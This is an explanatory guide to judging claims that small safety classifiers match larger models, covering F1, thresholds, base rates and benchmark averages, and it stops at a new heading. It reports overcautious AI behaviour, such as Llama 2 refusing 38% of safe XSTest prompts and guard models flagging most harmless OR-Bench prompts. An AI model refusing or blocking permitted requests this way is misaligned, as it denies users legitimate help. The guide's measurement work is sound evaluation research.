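# How to read claims that a small safety classifier matches a much larger model

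## What is a safety classifier, and how is it scored?

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. Companies that run chatbots use one to check users' requests, the chatbot's answers, or both, so that they can stop a dangerous request before the chatbot answers it or a dangerous answer before the user reads it. Researchers also use classifiers offline to count how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. A deployed classifier has to process every message, so a large one adds cost and delay to each exchange, and a small one that works equally well is commercially valuable. This is why many papers and product announcements report that a small classifier matches a model ten or a hundred times its size. The evidence is nearly always scores on public test sets.

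### What the classifier judges

Older moderation tools, made for online comments, gave the same kind of verdict on any text. *Llama Guard*, a safety classifier from Meta (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), separates classifying the user's message (prompt classification) from classifying the chatbot's reply (response classification). The two verdicts can differ. If a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot recommends stealing one from a zoo, the prompt is harmless but the response is harmful.

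Refusal detection is a separate task because harm labels cannot distinguish a refusal from a harmless answer. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), a helpful answer and a refusal are both harmless, but only the answer is useful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 safe prompts of this sort. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of them. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a single 7B classifier trained to detect harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. The researchers used it to filter Tulu 2, an open chat model, replacing the model's answer with a refusal whenever the classifier detected harm. The success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of benign prompts rose from zero to 0.4%.

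Datasets differ in whether they judge the prompt and response separately or together. In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), annotators judged each question and answer as one unit, so a pair with a nasty question counts as safe if the reply defuses it.

### The kinds of model

The smallest classifiers in these comparisons are usually encoders, which read the whole text and output a label in one pass. Common ones have a little over 100 million parameters. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested several in *ToxicChat*, including HateBERT, an encoder trained on abusive language, and roberta-base, which they fine-tuned themselves. Such an encoder has a fixed set of labels, so a developer who wants to forbid something new has to retrain it.

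Guard models are language models fine-tuned for moderation. Llama Guard was built from Llama 2 7B and WildGuard from Mistral 7B. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard in 0.6B, 4B and 8B sizes (Qwen, 2025). Most guard models are decoders that generate their verdict as text. Llama Guard, for example, takes a list of forbidden categories followed by the conversation, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". If the verdict is "unsafe", a second line gives the codes of the violated categories. A developer can edit the list without retraining the model, though the model may not follow the new list well.

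General models can classify text without moderation training. Someone writes an instruction, attaches the text and uses the model's answer as the label. *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) did this with GPT-4 and got 89% accuracy on 3,000 chatbot responses, compared with 72% for Perspective API, Google's service for moderating comments. In many claims that a small classifier matches a "much larger model", the larger model is a general model used this way, and in others it is a bigger guard model.

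The boundaries are less neat than the names suggest. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe OpenAI's moderation model as a lightweight decoder, but they replaced its output layer with eight small classification heads, each of which gives a score for one category. It generates no text. One variant of Qwen3Guard also has a classification head, which scores a reply token by token while the chatbot is still writing it. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

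### What the parameter count leaves out

Parameters are the learned numbers in a model. Their count determines how much memory the model needs and, in an ordinary design, how much arithmetic it does for each token, which is roughly two operations per parameter. A 0.6B model therefore does about a thirteenth as much arithmetic per token as an 8B model.

The compute and time needed for a verdict depend on how many tokens the model processes as well as on its size. Llama Guard's decision is complete at the first output token, while WildGuard writes three short lines. A general model instructed to reason before answering may write several hundred tokens, one after another, so a small model that reasons at length can be slower than a large one that does not.

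Longer inputs also take more compute. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) trained the same 8B model with two styles of instruction. One pass through the training data took 12 minutes when the instruction only named the harm categories, and an hour on the same eight GPUs when it described each category in full. They also point out that ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, handles one policy at a time, so checking a text against several categories takes several runs.

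The larger model's size can also be ambiguous or unknown. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. Qwen3-235B-A22B, one of the models Qwen used to label its training data, has 235 billion parameters but activates 22 billion per token. Makers of closed models often don't publish a size at all. Vidgen and colleagues had to list GPT-4's as unknown, and any claim about how many times smaller a classifier is than GPT-4 relies on a guess.

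### From a confusion matrix to a score

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 prompts, of which 200 are harmful, and a classifier flags 240. A confusion matrix sorts the prompts by their true label and the label the classifier gave them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 60 | 740 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 180/240 = 0.75. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, 180/200 = 0.90. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake, 60/800 = 7.5%. Readers can easily confuse this rate with one minus precision, which is the share of flagged items that are harmless, 60/240 = 25%.

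F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / 1.65 ≈ 0.82

You can also compute the same number directly from the counts. It is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of that doubled figure and both kinds of error: 360 / (360 + 60 + 20) = 0.818. Papers often multiply this by 100 and report it as 81.8. The formula doesn't use the 740 harmless prompts that the classifier correctly let through.

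F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. On real chatbot prompts, Lin and colleagues measured a precision of 90.9% and a recall of 2.7% for Perspective API. The ordinary average of those scores is about 47%, but the F1 is 5.3%. HateBERT had a high recall (77.3%) but a low precision (6.3%), and its F1 was 11.6%.

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, which is 92% in the worked example. Researchers mostly avoid it because a classifier that never flagged anything would still score 80% here. The problem is worse in live traffic. Markov and colleagues found that only 3.4% of randomly sampled production text deserved any harm label, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be 96.6% accurate on that traffic.

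### The threshold

Many classifiers output a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Llama Guard's score is the probability the model assigns to its first output word. The results below are for the same imaginary classifier and 1,000 prompts, at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful flagged (of 200) | Harmless flagged (of 800) | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
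|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 190 | 160 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 20% | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 180 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 150 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 1.25% | 0.83 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 makes the same model flag 50 fewer harmless prompts but miss 30 more harmful ones. Which setting is better depends on how serious each type of error is. F1 is almost identical in the two rows, so it can't be used to choose between them.

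Published comparisons use different thresholds. Lin and colleagues ran Perspective API at 0.7, the threshold its website recommended, while Vidgen and colleagues used 0.5. Qwen built a similar choice into its guard models by adding a third label, "controversial", which counts as harmful in strict mode and harmless in loose mode. For the 8B model, switching from strict to loose raises F1 on ToxicChat from 68.9 to 82.8 but lowers it on the first version of the Aegis test from 91.4 to 76.0.

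One way to avoid depending on a single threshold is to measure performance across all of them. Markov and colleagues plot precision against recall as the threshold changes and report the area under the curve. This requires a graded score, because a general model that only answers yes or no gives only one point on the curve.

### The recurring test sets

The same nine public test sets appear in many papers, and several were originally made for another purpose. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) was designed to compare methods of attacking chatbots. XSTest measures over-refusal. The SafeRLHF data, which *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes as a sibling of BeaverTails, is meant for training chatbots. Rao and colleagues adapted most of these sets for scoring classifiers, and Qwen generally follows their settings for its English tests. The table therefore counts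 the items that Rao and colleagues scored, except for Aegis 2.0, which came out later.

| Test set | Items | Share harmful | Source of the texts | Labelled by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 texts | 31% | Web pages and model-written text | OpenAI's annotators |
| ToxicChat | 2,853 prompts | 13% | Real users of the Vicuna chatbot demo | Four researchers |
| Aegis 2.0 | 1,984 prompts and prompt–response pairs | 52% (all human-labelled data) | Existing prompt collections; replies mostly from Mistral-7B | Twelve annotators; three language models for some replies |
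| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 prompts | 100% | Written by the authors | The authors |
| HarmBench | 239 prompts; 602 responses | 100%; 45% | Prompts by the authors; responses from chatbots, some under attack | The authors (prompts) |
| WildGuardTest | 1,756 prompts; 1,766 responses | 46%; 17% | Model-written prompts and responses | Three annotators per item |
| BeaverTails | 3,021 question–answer pairs | 57% | Red-team questions; answers from Alpaca-7B | More than 70 crowdworkers |
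| SafeRLHF | 2,000 question–answer pairs | 50% | Questions shared with BeaverTails; answers from Llama-family models | Human annotators |
| XSTest | 446 responses | 17% | Chatbot responses to the XSTest prompts | Human annotators |

Several of these figures differ from those in the datasets' own papers, usually because the classifier papers use only part of a dataset. ToxicChat has 10,166 prompts, 7.1% of them toxic. Lin and colleagues treated prompts with very low Perspective API scores as non-toxic and labelled the rest by hand. Classifiers are scored only on the hand-labelled part of the test half, where toxic prompts are more common. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, but Rao and colleagues left out those that come with images or long context passages. The larger release of BeaverTails has more than 330,000 labelled pairs, 55% of them unsafe, which is close to the share in the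 sample of 3,021. SafeRLHF is evenly split because Rao and colleagues took 1,000 questions that had both a safe and an unsafe answer.

For Aegis 2.0, the 52% is the harmful share of the 29,048 human-labelled examples from which most of the dataset comes. This figure counts the 3,840 examples that annotators marked "needs caution" as safe, as Ghosh and colleagues do in their experiments. If those count as harmful, the share is 65%. The first Aegis test set is a different, smaller set of 359 prompts, and a column headed "Aegis" may refer to either.

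For two entries in the table above, the text of *WildGuard* disagrees with its own statistics table, so we had to choose between them. The text gives WildGuardTest 1,725 prompt–response pairs, while the statistics table lists 1,756 prompts, 1,766 responses and 1,777 refusal labels. We used the statistics table's counts because they add up to exactly the 5,299 labelled items that the paper reports. For XSTest, the text gives 368 harmful responses and 78 benign ones, while the statistics table gives 78 harmful and 368 benign. The statistics table must be right, because the refusal labels for the same collection show that only 271 responses complied with the request. A refusal is not a harmful response, so at most 271 could be harmful.

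In every prompt set except ToxicChat, at least 31% of the prompts are harmful, compared with the 3.4% that Markov and colleagues found in OpenAI's traffic. SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompt set contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flags every text gets a perfect score of 100 on them.

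## What do published claims that a small classifier matches a larger model say?

The seven claims below date from 2023 onwards, and in each case the makers of the small classifier ran or compiled the comparison themselves. Meta published Llama Guard. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, developed WildGuard with two universities. Alibaba developed Qwen3Guard, and another Alibaba group, AAIG, describes its own model in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026). Astroware AI, a US company, presents its model in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). The French company Mistral AI published a technical report, *Shieldstral* by Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), and a few days later a product announcement, *Introducing Shieldstral*. Prem, an AI infrastructure company, announced its model in the undated *MiniGuard-v0.1*.

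All these organisations give their classifiers away, so the companies can't profit from selling the models, but a good score can still bring in customers. Prem invites developers with cost or latency problems to get in touch, and Mistral's announcement appears on the site where it sells its platform and services.

| Small classifier | Larger model | Size ratio | Measure | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
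| Llama Guard 7B (2023) | OpenAI's moderation service | None claimed | Area under the precision–recall curve, ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 |
| WildGuard 7B (2024) | GPT-4 | Unknown | Average F1, five prompt sets | 86.1 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B (2025) | PolyGuard 7B | 12 | Average F1, seven prompt sets | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B (2026) | PolyGuard 7B | 12 | Average F1, ten prompt sets | 82.5 | 79.4 |
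| HaloGuard 0.8B (2026) | PolyGuard 7B | 9 | Average F1, seven prompt sets | 90.9 | 87.0 |
| Shieldstral 3B (2026) | gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 7 | Average F1, text tests | 84.9 | 84.9 |
| MiniGuard 0.6B (undated) | Nemotron-Guard 8B | 13 | Macro F1, one test set | 0.893 | 0.897 |

PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model from 2025, appears three times because it had the best average among the outside models in all three comparisons. The papers often advertise a comparison with a different model or with a group of models.

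### The claims in order

Llama Guard was the larger model in its comparison. Inan and colleagues wrote that it matched or exceeded existing moderation tools, but they also argued that the small models behind those tools limited them. On ToxicChat, which none of the models had trained on, Llama Guard scored higher than OpenAI's service. On OpenAI's own test set it scored slightly lower, 0.847 to 0.856. It had a large lead, 0.945 to 0.764, on Meta's own prompts, a random quarter of the data Meta had collected and labelled for the project. Llama Guard was trained on the other three quarters.

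By 2024, a 7B model such as WildGuard counted as small. Rao and colleagues reported that WildGuard matched and sometimes beat GPT-4. That reasonably describes the prompt results, where WildGuard also led on the team's own test set, 88.9 to 87.9. On responses, it scored higher than GPT-4 on the public sets (82.4 to 82.0) but lower on the team's own (75.4 to 77.3). On refusals, it scored lower, 88.6 to 92.4.

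The percentages in that paper mix two units. WildGuard's "1.8%" lead on public prompts is a relative difference, equal to 1.5 points of F1. Its "3.9%" lead on adversarial prompts is an absolute difference of 3.9 points.

Qwen then claimed that a 0.6B model rivals or exceeds guard models more than ten times larger. The model's average of 88.1 on prompts uses the better of its strict-mode and loose-mode scores for each test set. A user would normally have to pick one mode without knowing which would score better. The average is 84.7 in strict mode and 84.6 in loose mode, both below PolyGuard (87.0) and WildGuard (85.8). The evidence is stronger for responses, where the 0.6B model averages 81.6 in strict mode and 81.1 in loose mode, compared with 79.9 for WildGuard, the best of the older guards.

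The YuFeng-XGuard comparison uses ten prompt sets, and its 0.6B model ranks second to the group's own 8B model. The 0.6B model's average is about three points higher than PolyGuard's because of a single over-refusal benchmark, where both models do badly but the 0.6B model scores 41.8 and PolyGuard 10.3. Both average 87.1 on the other nine sets.

HaloGuard has the widest lead and the largest size ratio, but against different opponents. Its abstract mentions baselines "over 30 times larger", which can only mean ShieldGemma 27B, with an average of 70.0. ShieldGemma 9B scores 70.4 in Qwen's table, so tripling the size did not improve ShieldGemma's score on these tests, and the 27B model was no harder to beat than the 9B one. PolyGuard, the strongest opponent, is about nine times HaloGuard's size.

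*HaloGuard 1.0* gives the same scores for the other models as Qwen published, except that it includes Qwen3Guard only in strict mode. This makes the 8B Qwen3Guard's average 86.2, not the 90.0 that Qwen reported. The lower number is more sensible for a comparison with a model that runs at fixed settings. HaloGuard's lead doesn't extend to other languages. PolyGuard scores 87.1 to HaloGuard's 86.1 on a separate test in 17 languages.

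Shieldstral ties with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open OpenAI model that reasons about a written policy before giving its verdict. The claimed size ratio of nearly seven refers to total parameters. According to the model page for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the 20b version has 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion on each token, not much more than Shieldstral's 3 billion. Shieldstral is faster largely because it answers in one token, while the OpenAI model first writes out its reasoning.

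Mistral also built a test of how well classifiers apply policies written by the user. OpenAI's 20B model scored 94.1 on it, and Shieldstral scored 91.3. Mistral still lists policy adaptability among the areas where Shieldstral "matches or outperforms" open guard models up to seven times its size. The 20B model is the only one that large in the comparison. The same announcement uses "outperforms" in its summary and "matches" in the sentence below it.

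### What "matches" can mean

In Shieldstral's case, "matches" means an equal average score on a particular collection of tests, and models with equal averages may still make different mistakes. For example, *CoPE* (2025) reports an F1 of 84% on Ethos, a hate speech benchmark, for both CoPE-A, a 9B classifier, and GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI. CoPE-A's precision is 80% and its recall 88%, while GPT-4o's are 91% and 78%. For every 100 hateful items, CoPE-A catches 88 and raises 22 false alarms, while GPT-4o catches 78 and raises about 8. A moderation team could reasonably prefer either one.

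Other authors count a small deficit as a match. This is reasonable if they say beforehand how large a deficit they would accept, and why. Otherwise they can set the standard after seeing the result. In the multilingual test, *HaloGuard 1.0* says the 0.8B model trails PolyGuard by about a point and the 4B model, which is 0.9 points ahead, edges past it. A few lines later it describes both sizes as "matching" the PolyGuard models. Rao and colleagues describe WildGuard as within 4.1% of GPT-4 on refusals, but don't explain why a gap that large would be acceptable.

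A third kind of claim gives the small model's score as a percentage of the larger model's. Prem announced that MiniGuard matches NVIDIA's Nemotron-Guard-8B at "99.5% benchmark accuracy". That figure is MiniGuard's macro F1 divided by Nemotron-Guard's (0.893 / 0.897), not an accuracy. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. Both scores come from the English test portion of one NVIDIA dataset, and Prem trained MiniGuard on its training portion plus about 1,200 synthetic examples.

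Percentages of this sort make models look closer than they are, because even a poor classifier gets a sizeable share of the larger model's score. Before any safety training, the 0.6B model that Prem started from had a macro F1 of 0.525, which by the same calculation is 59% of Nemotron-Guard's "accuracy". Prem could have just reported the gap of 0.004 in macro F1, which is small however one expresses it.

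The percentage matters more on production data, where MiniGuard retains 91.1% of Nemotron-Guard's macro F1, because Prem doesn't publish the scores behind the ratio. If Nemotron-Guard scored 0.90, MiniGuard scored about 0.82. If it scored 0.70, MiniGuard scored about 0.64, and one might not want to deploy either model. The production result is also more relevant to a buyer, but the headline uses the benchmark result.

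Another claim is that the small model gets an equal score at lower cost, which requires measuring the cost, as Prem did. Serving a million requests costs $15.54 with MiniGuard and $46.93 with Nemotron-Guard. With one request at a time, 95% of MiniGuard's answers arrive within 67 milliseconds, compared with 165 for the larger model. MiniGuard is 13 times smaller but only about three times cheaper and two and a half times faster. Its 91.1% result on production data also means that it scores lower than the larger model on real traffic.

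The most ambitious meaning is that the small model could replace the large one in a product. Prem calls MiniGuard a "drop-in replacement" for Nemotron-Guard because it accepts the same prompt and produces the same output format. That format includes the categories of harm as well as the safe or unsafe verdict, but Prem gives no scores for the categories. Other small models lack functions that their larger opponents have:

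- HaloGuard judges only prompts, while PolyGuard also judges responses.
- The 0.6B YuFeng-XGuard did not receive the training that lets its 8B version follow new rules supplied at run time.

Neither gap affects an average F1 on prompts. Rao and colleagues came closer to measuring usefulness when they put WildGuard in front of a chatbot and counted successful jailbreaks. But in that experiment they compared it with four other open guard configurations, not with GPT-4, so the results can't support the claim that WildGuard matches GPT-4.

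### Who the larger model is

When a small classifier beats a larger guard model from another developer, the result shows at most that the larger model's extra parameters did not make it better on these tests. It doesn't show that size is unimportant, because the two models also differ in their training data, their definitions of harm and the age of their underlying language models. Comparisons within a model family remove some of these differences, and in them the larger model still tends to score higher on average. HaloGuard's 4B version scores 92.1 and its 0.8B version 90.9. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard's 8B version scores 86.2 and its 0.6B version 84.7.

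GPT-4, a general model, had to work from instructions, while WildGuard had been trained on almost 87,000 examples. A win for the small model in such a comparison can show that specialised training makes up for smaller size on this task, at least against the instructions the researchers wrote. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports a similar result among the company's own models. On an internal test, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 43.6% and the 120b version 46.3%, and both beat gpt-5-thinking, a general reasoning model. OpenAI called this especially surprising given how small the two models are. The test gives each model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if it is right under all of them, which helps explain why even the winning models scored below 50%.

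Some small classifiers are compared with their teacher, the larger model whose outputs they learned from. AAIG distilled the 0.6B YuFeng-XGuard from the 8B version, and the student averages 82.5 on prompts and 84.8 on responses, close to the teacher's 82.8 and 85.7. The differences are larger on some individual benchmarks. The student is nine points behind on the XSTest responses (79.7 versus 88.8) and three points ahead on the ToxicChat prompts. At best, such a comparison shows how much of the teacher's ability the student retained. It doesn't show whether the teacher was any good, so readers also need a comparison with an unrelated model.

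*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) likewise uses Llama Guard 3 as both teacher and baseline. It excludes several other guard models on the grounds that their harm categories differ too much from those of its student models for a direct comparison. That reason is defensible, but excluding those models makes the teacher a more important baseline.

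The larger model in a comparison may also have helped train the smaller one. WildGuard was compared with GPT-4, which also wrote some of WildGuard's training prompts and responses and supplied labels that Rao and colleagues used to filter others. In a sample of 500 items they checked, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 92% of the labels for prompt harm and 82% of those for response harm. It is unclear whether Prem also compared MiniGuard with its own teacher. The main text of the announcement describes training on Nemotron-Guard's reasoning, which would make the larger model in the comparison the teacher. The appendix instead names gpt-oss-safeguard-120b as the source of the reasoning. If the appendix is right, Nemotron-Guard is just a larger guard model from another company.

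## What can an F1 score or a benchmark average hide?

Makers of small classifiers mostly support their claims with an F1 score averaged over several test sets. Two classifiers with the same average can behave very differently in a product, because F1 depends on the mix of items in the test and combines missed harm and false alarms into one number.

### The score for flagging everything

Imagine a classifier that flags every item. It misses nothing, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals the base rate p, the share of test items that are harmful. The formula for F1 then gives

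F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

A classifier that flags every item has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of items that are harmful. This is 0.47 at p = 0.31, 0.67 at p = 0.5 and 1 at p = 1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that a classifier with no information about the items maximises its expected F1 by flagging all of them, whatever the value of p. A classifier can therefore score 0.67 on a balanced test without any ability to recognise harm.

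Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, list the harmless and harmful items in the common prompt sets, and the baseline follows from their counts. (They count 1,725 prompts in WildGuardTest, not 1,756.)

| Prompt set | Harmless | Harmful | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 2,491 | 362 | 22.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,158 | 522 | 47.4 |
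| WildGuardTest | 971 | 754 | 60.8 |
| Aegis (first version) | 126 | 233 | 78.7 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| HarmBench | 0 | 239 | 100 |

The same F1 can be good on one dataset and poor on another. An F1 of 75 is more than 50 points above the baseline on ToxicChat but below the baseline on Aegis.

WildGuard's 86.1 and GPT-4's 84.6 are averages over five of these sets (all except WildGuardTest). A classifier that flagged everything would average 69.7 on the same five, so only about 30 points separate no skill from a perfect score.

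The Qwen and HaloGuard evaluations use seven prompt sets, these six plus Aegis 2.0. If about 52% of the Aegis 2.0 prompts are harmful, as in the dataset's human-labelled examples, a classifier that flags everything would have an average F1 score of about 68 across the seven sets. ShieldGemma 27B, the model that HaloGuard's claim describes as "over 30 times larger", averages 70.0. A classifier with no skill would therefore score within about two points of ShieldGemma, so beating ShieldGemma is weak evidence that a small classifier is good. The similar scores don't mean that ShieldGemma itself flags everything.

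### Tests with only harmful items

SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts contain nothing harmless, so a classifier can't raise a false alarm on them. Its precision is 1 as long as it flags anything, and F1 depends on recall alone:

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall)

The F1 formula also makes misses look smaller. With no false positives, a classifier that misses one harmful item in ten has an F1 of 94.7%, and one that misses one in five still has 88.9%. NeuralTrust's *Prompt Guard OSS Small* is a 140M-parameter encoder that detects jailbreaks and attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. Its model card reports a recall of 92.7% and an F1 of 96.2% on a set of 927 attacks, and warns that sets containing only attacks can't measure false positives.

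Test sets that contain only harmful prompts also do little to separate good classifiers from mediocre ones. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, tested six guard models on the same seven prompt sets. Their company, Exstill, designs chips and made two of the six models. On the two all-harmful sets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, all six scored between 97.6 and 100. On ToxicChat they ranged from 50.9 to 83.1. The two all-harmful sets make up two sevenths of the average, so they raise every model's average and shrink the differences between models.

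The same comparison also tests false alarms directly, and it shows a difference between two guards that their average F1 scores hide. Exstill's 1.7B guard averages 88.0 on the seven prompt sets, and Qwen3Guard 0.6B averages 88.1. On OR-Bench hard-1k, a thousand harmless prompts that sound toxic, Exstill's guard flags 14.9% and Qwen3Guard flags 72.7%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which averages 86.3, flags 90.5%. These prompts are deliberately difficult, so no product would see such rates on ordinary traffic, and Exstill had an interest in choosing a test on which its own models do well. The gap is smaller on PHTest, another collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, where Exstill's guard flags 20.0% and Qwen3Guard flags 29.2%.

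### False alarms in real traffic

Suppose classifier A has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, while classifier B has a recall of 88% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. On a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, A misses 100 harmful items and raises 50 false alarms. B misses 120 and raises 5 false alarms. Their F1 scores are about 92 and 93, although A raises ten times as many false alarms.

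To see what happens at other base rates, it helps to write F1 in terms of recall (R) and the false-positive rate (FPR). For each harmful item the test contains (1 − p)/p harmless ones, so

F1 = 2R / (1 + R + FPR × (1 − p)/p)

On a balanced test, the last fraction is 1, so a false-positive rate of 5% adds only 0.05 to the denominator. When one item in a thousand is harmful, the fraction is 999 and the same rate adds almost 50. The table applies the formula to A and B, and includes the 3.4% base rate that Markov and colleagues found in OpenAI's traffic.

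| Share of items harmful | Precision of A | Precision of B | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.7 | 93.6 |
| 50% | 94.7% | 99.4% | 92.3 | 93.4 |
| 3.4% | 38.8% | 86.1% | 54.2 | 87.0 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 15.0% | 3.5 | 25.6 |

Both classifiers are the same in every row, but A scores higher than the other on the all-harmful test, slightly lower on the balanced one and much lower at realistic base rates.

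In a million messages of which 1,000 are harmful, classifier A catches 900 and wrongly flags 49,950 harmless messages. Classifier B catches 880 and wrongly flags 4,995. For each additional harmful message it catches, A raises more than 2,200 additional false alarms. That might be acceptable if a flag only sends the message to a second classifier and the harm is very serious, but it would be hard to justify if a flag blocks the user.

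When attacks are rare, even a very low false-positive rate can leave precision below one half. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that faces 100,000 interactions, 100 of them attacks. If it stops 90% of the attacks and wrongly intervenes in 0.1% of the harmless interactions, its precision is 47.4%. Operators rarely know their base rate exactly, so the paper recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates.

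A related remedy is to recalculate F1 at a chosen base rate, which makes scores from tests with different mixes easier to compare. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) calls this calibrated F1. The calculation requires recall and the false-positive rate. F1 alone isn't enough, because very different classifiers can have nearly the same F1.

Two classifiers with similar F1 scores can make very different errors. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark separate from the guard model called PolyGuard, tested 19 moderation systems on matched safe and unsafe examples. In the legal domain, Llama Guard 2 has an F1 of 62.2 and a recall of 86.6%, while MDJudge 2 has an F1 of 65.6 and a recall of 49.7%. Those figures imply a precision of roughly 49% for Llama Guard 2 and 96% for MDJudge 2. If the safe and unsafe examples are equal in number, Llama Guard 2 wrongly flags about nine in ten of the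 safe ones and MDJudge 2 about one in fifty, and both have a lower F1 than the 66.7 that flagging everything would earn.

Reporting recall without false positives hides even more. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* ranks 14 guard models on 79,331 samples, filtered to keep only "safety-relevant content". It treats recall as the critical measure, on the grounds that missed harm is riskier than a false alarm. Qwen's 4B guard comes first with 84% recall, ahead of the 12B Llama Guard and the 20B gpt-oss-safeguard, and the abstract concludes that size doesn't correlate with detection performance.

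A classifier that flagged everything would have topped that ranking with 100%. In Exstill's tests, Qwen's 4B guard flagged 82.2% of the OR-Bench hard prompts and the 12B Llama Guard 4 flagged 10.6%, so at least some of Qwen's lead over Llama Guard probably comes from flagging more readily. That doesn't explain Qwen's lead over gpt-oss-safeguard, which flagged even more of those prompts. But gpt-oss-safeguard's behaviour depends on the policy in its instructions, and the two tests may have used different policies.

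### Which F1, and which average?

Some papers report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes, as Prem did for MiniGuard. The earlier example of a classifier that flagged 240 of 1,000 prompts had an F1 of 81.8 for the harmful class. For the harmless class, with 740 correct verdicts and 80 errors, F1 is 1,480 / (1,480 + 80), or 94.9. Macro F1 is therefore 88.3, and weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size, is 92.3. A paper could truthfully report 81.8, 88.3 or 92.3 as the F1 for the same verdicts.

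Macro F1 penalizes a classifier that flags everything. On a balanced test, that classifier gets an F1 of 66.7 for the harmful class but zero for the harmless one, so its macro F1 is only 33.3. When harm is rare, weighted F1 can be high even for a classifier that never flags anything. If 3.4% of items are harmful, such a classifier has a weighted F1 of about 95 and a macro F1 of about 49.

The choice between macro and weighted F1 also affects how much a small model seems to gain from training. Training raised the macro F1 of Prem's 0.6B model by 37 points, but its weighted F1 by only 25 (from 63.7 to 88.9).

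Macro F1 still depends on the base rate because it includes precision, which rises and falls with the share of items in each class (*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, 2024). Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, also found two formulas in use under the name "macro F1". One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The other averages precision and recall across the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of those averages. The two results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and can rank classifiers differently.

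The two formulas for macro F1 differ most when a classifier makes nearly all its errors in one direction. On ToxicChat, Perspective API missed almost all the toxic prompts but raised few false alarms. If 7.1% of the prompts were toxic, as in the full dataset, its macro F1 is about 51 by the first formula and 66 by the second. Both scores make it look far more useful than its F1 of 5.3 for the harmful class does.

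An average across test sets also depends on how the sets are weighted. An unweighted average counts every set equally, so the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests matter as much as the 2,853 in ToxicChat. A size-weighted average counts each set in proportion to its number of items. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) uses both to compare LeanGuard, a 395M encoder, with GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. The paper takes a size-weighted average within each of three tasks (harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals), then the unweighted mean of the three. Refusal detection therefore makes up a third of the headline score, although a refusal label doesn't indicate whether anything was harmful.

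Na's table gives the scores of WildGuard 7B and GuardReasoner 1B on six prompt sets, which is enough to try both kinds of average.

| Average over six prompt sets | WildGuard 7B | GuardReasoner 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 86.6 | 85.9 |
| Size-weighted | 78.0 | 78.3 |

Which model scores higher depends on the averaging method. Weighting by size also lowers both scores by about eight points, because ToxicChat's share of the average rises from 17% to 41% and both models score poorly on it. Neither method is correct in general. The size of a public test set mostly reflects how much text its makers could afford to label, not how often a product will meet that kind of text. A lead of a point or less that disappears when the weighting changes is weak evidence that one model is better.

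### Comparing at a fixed false-positive rate

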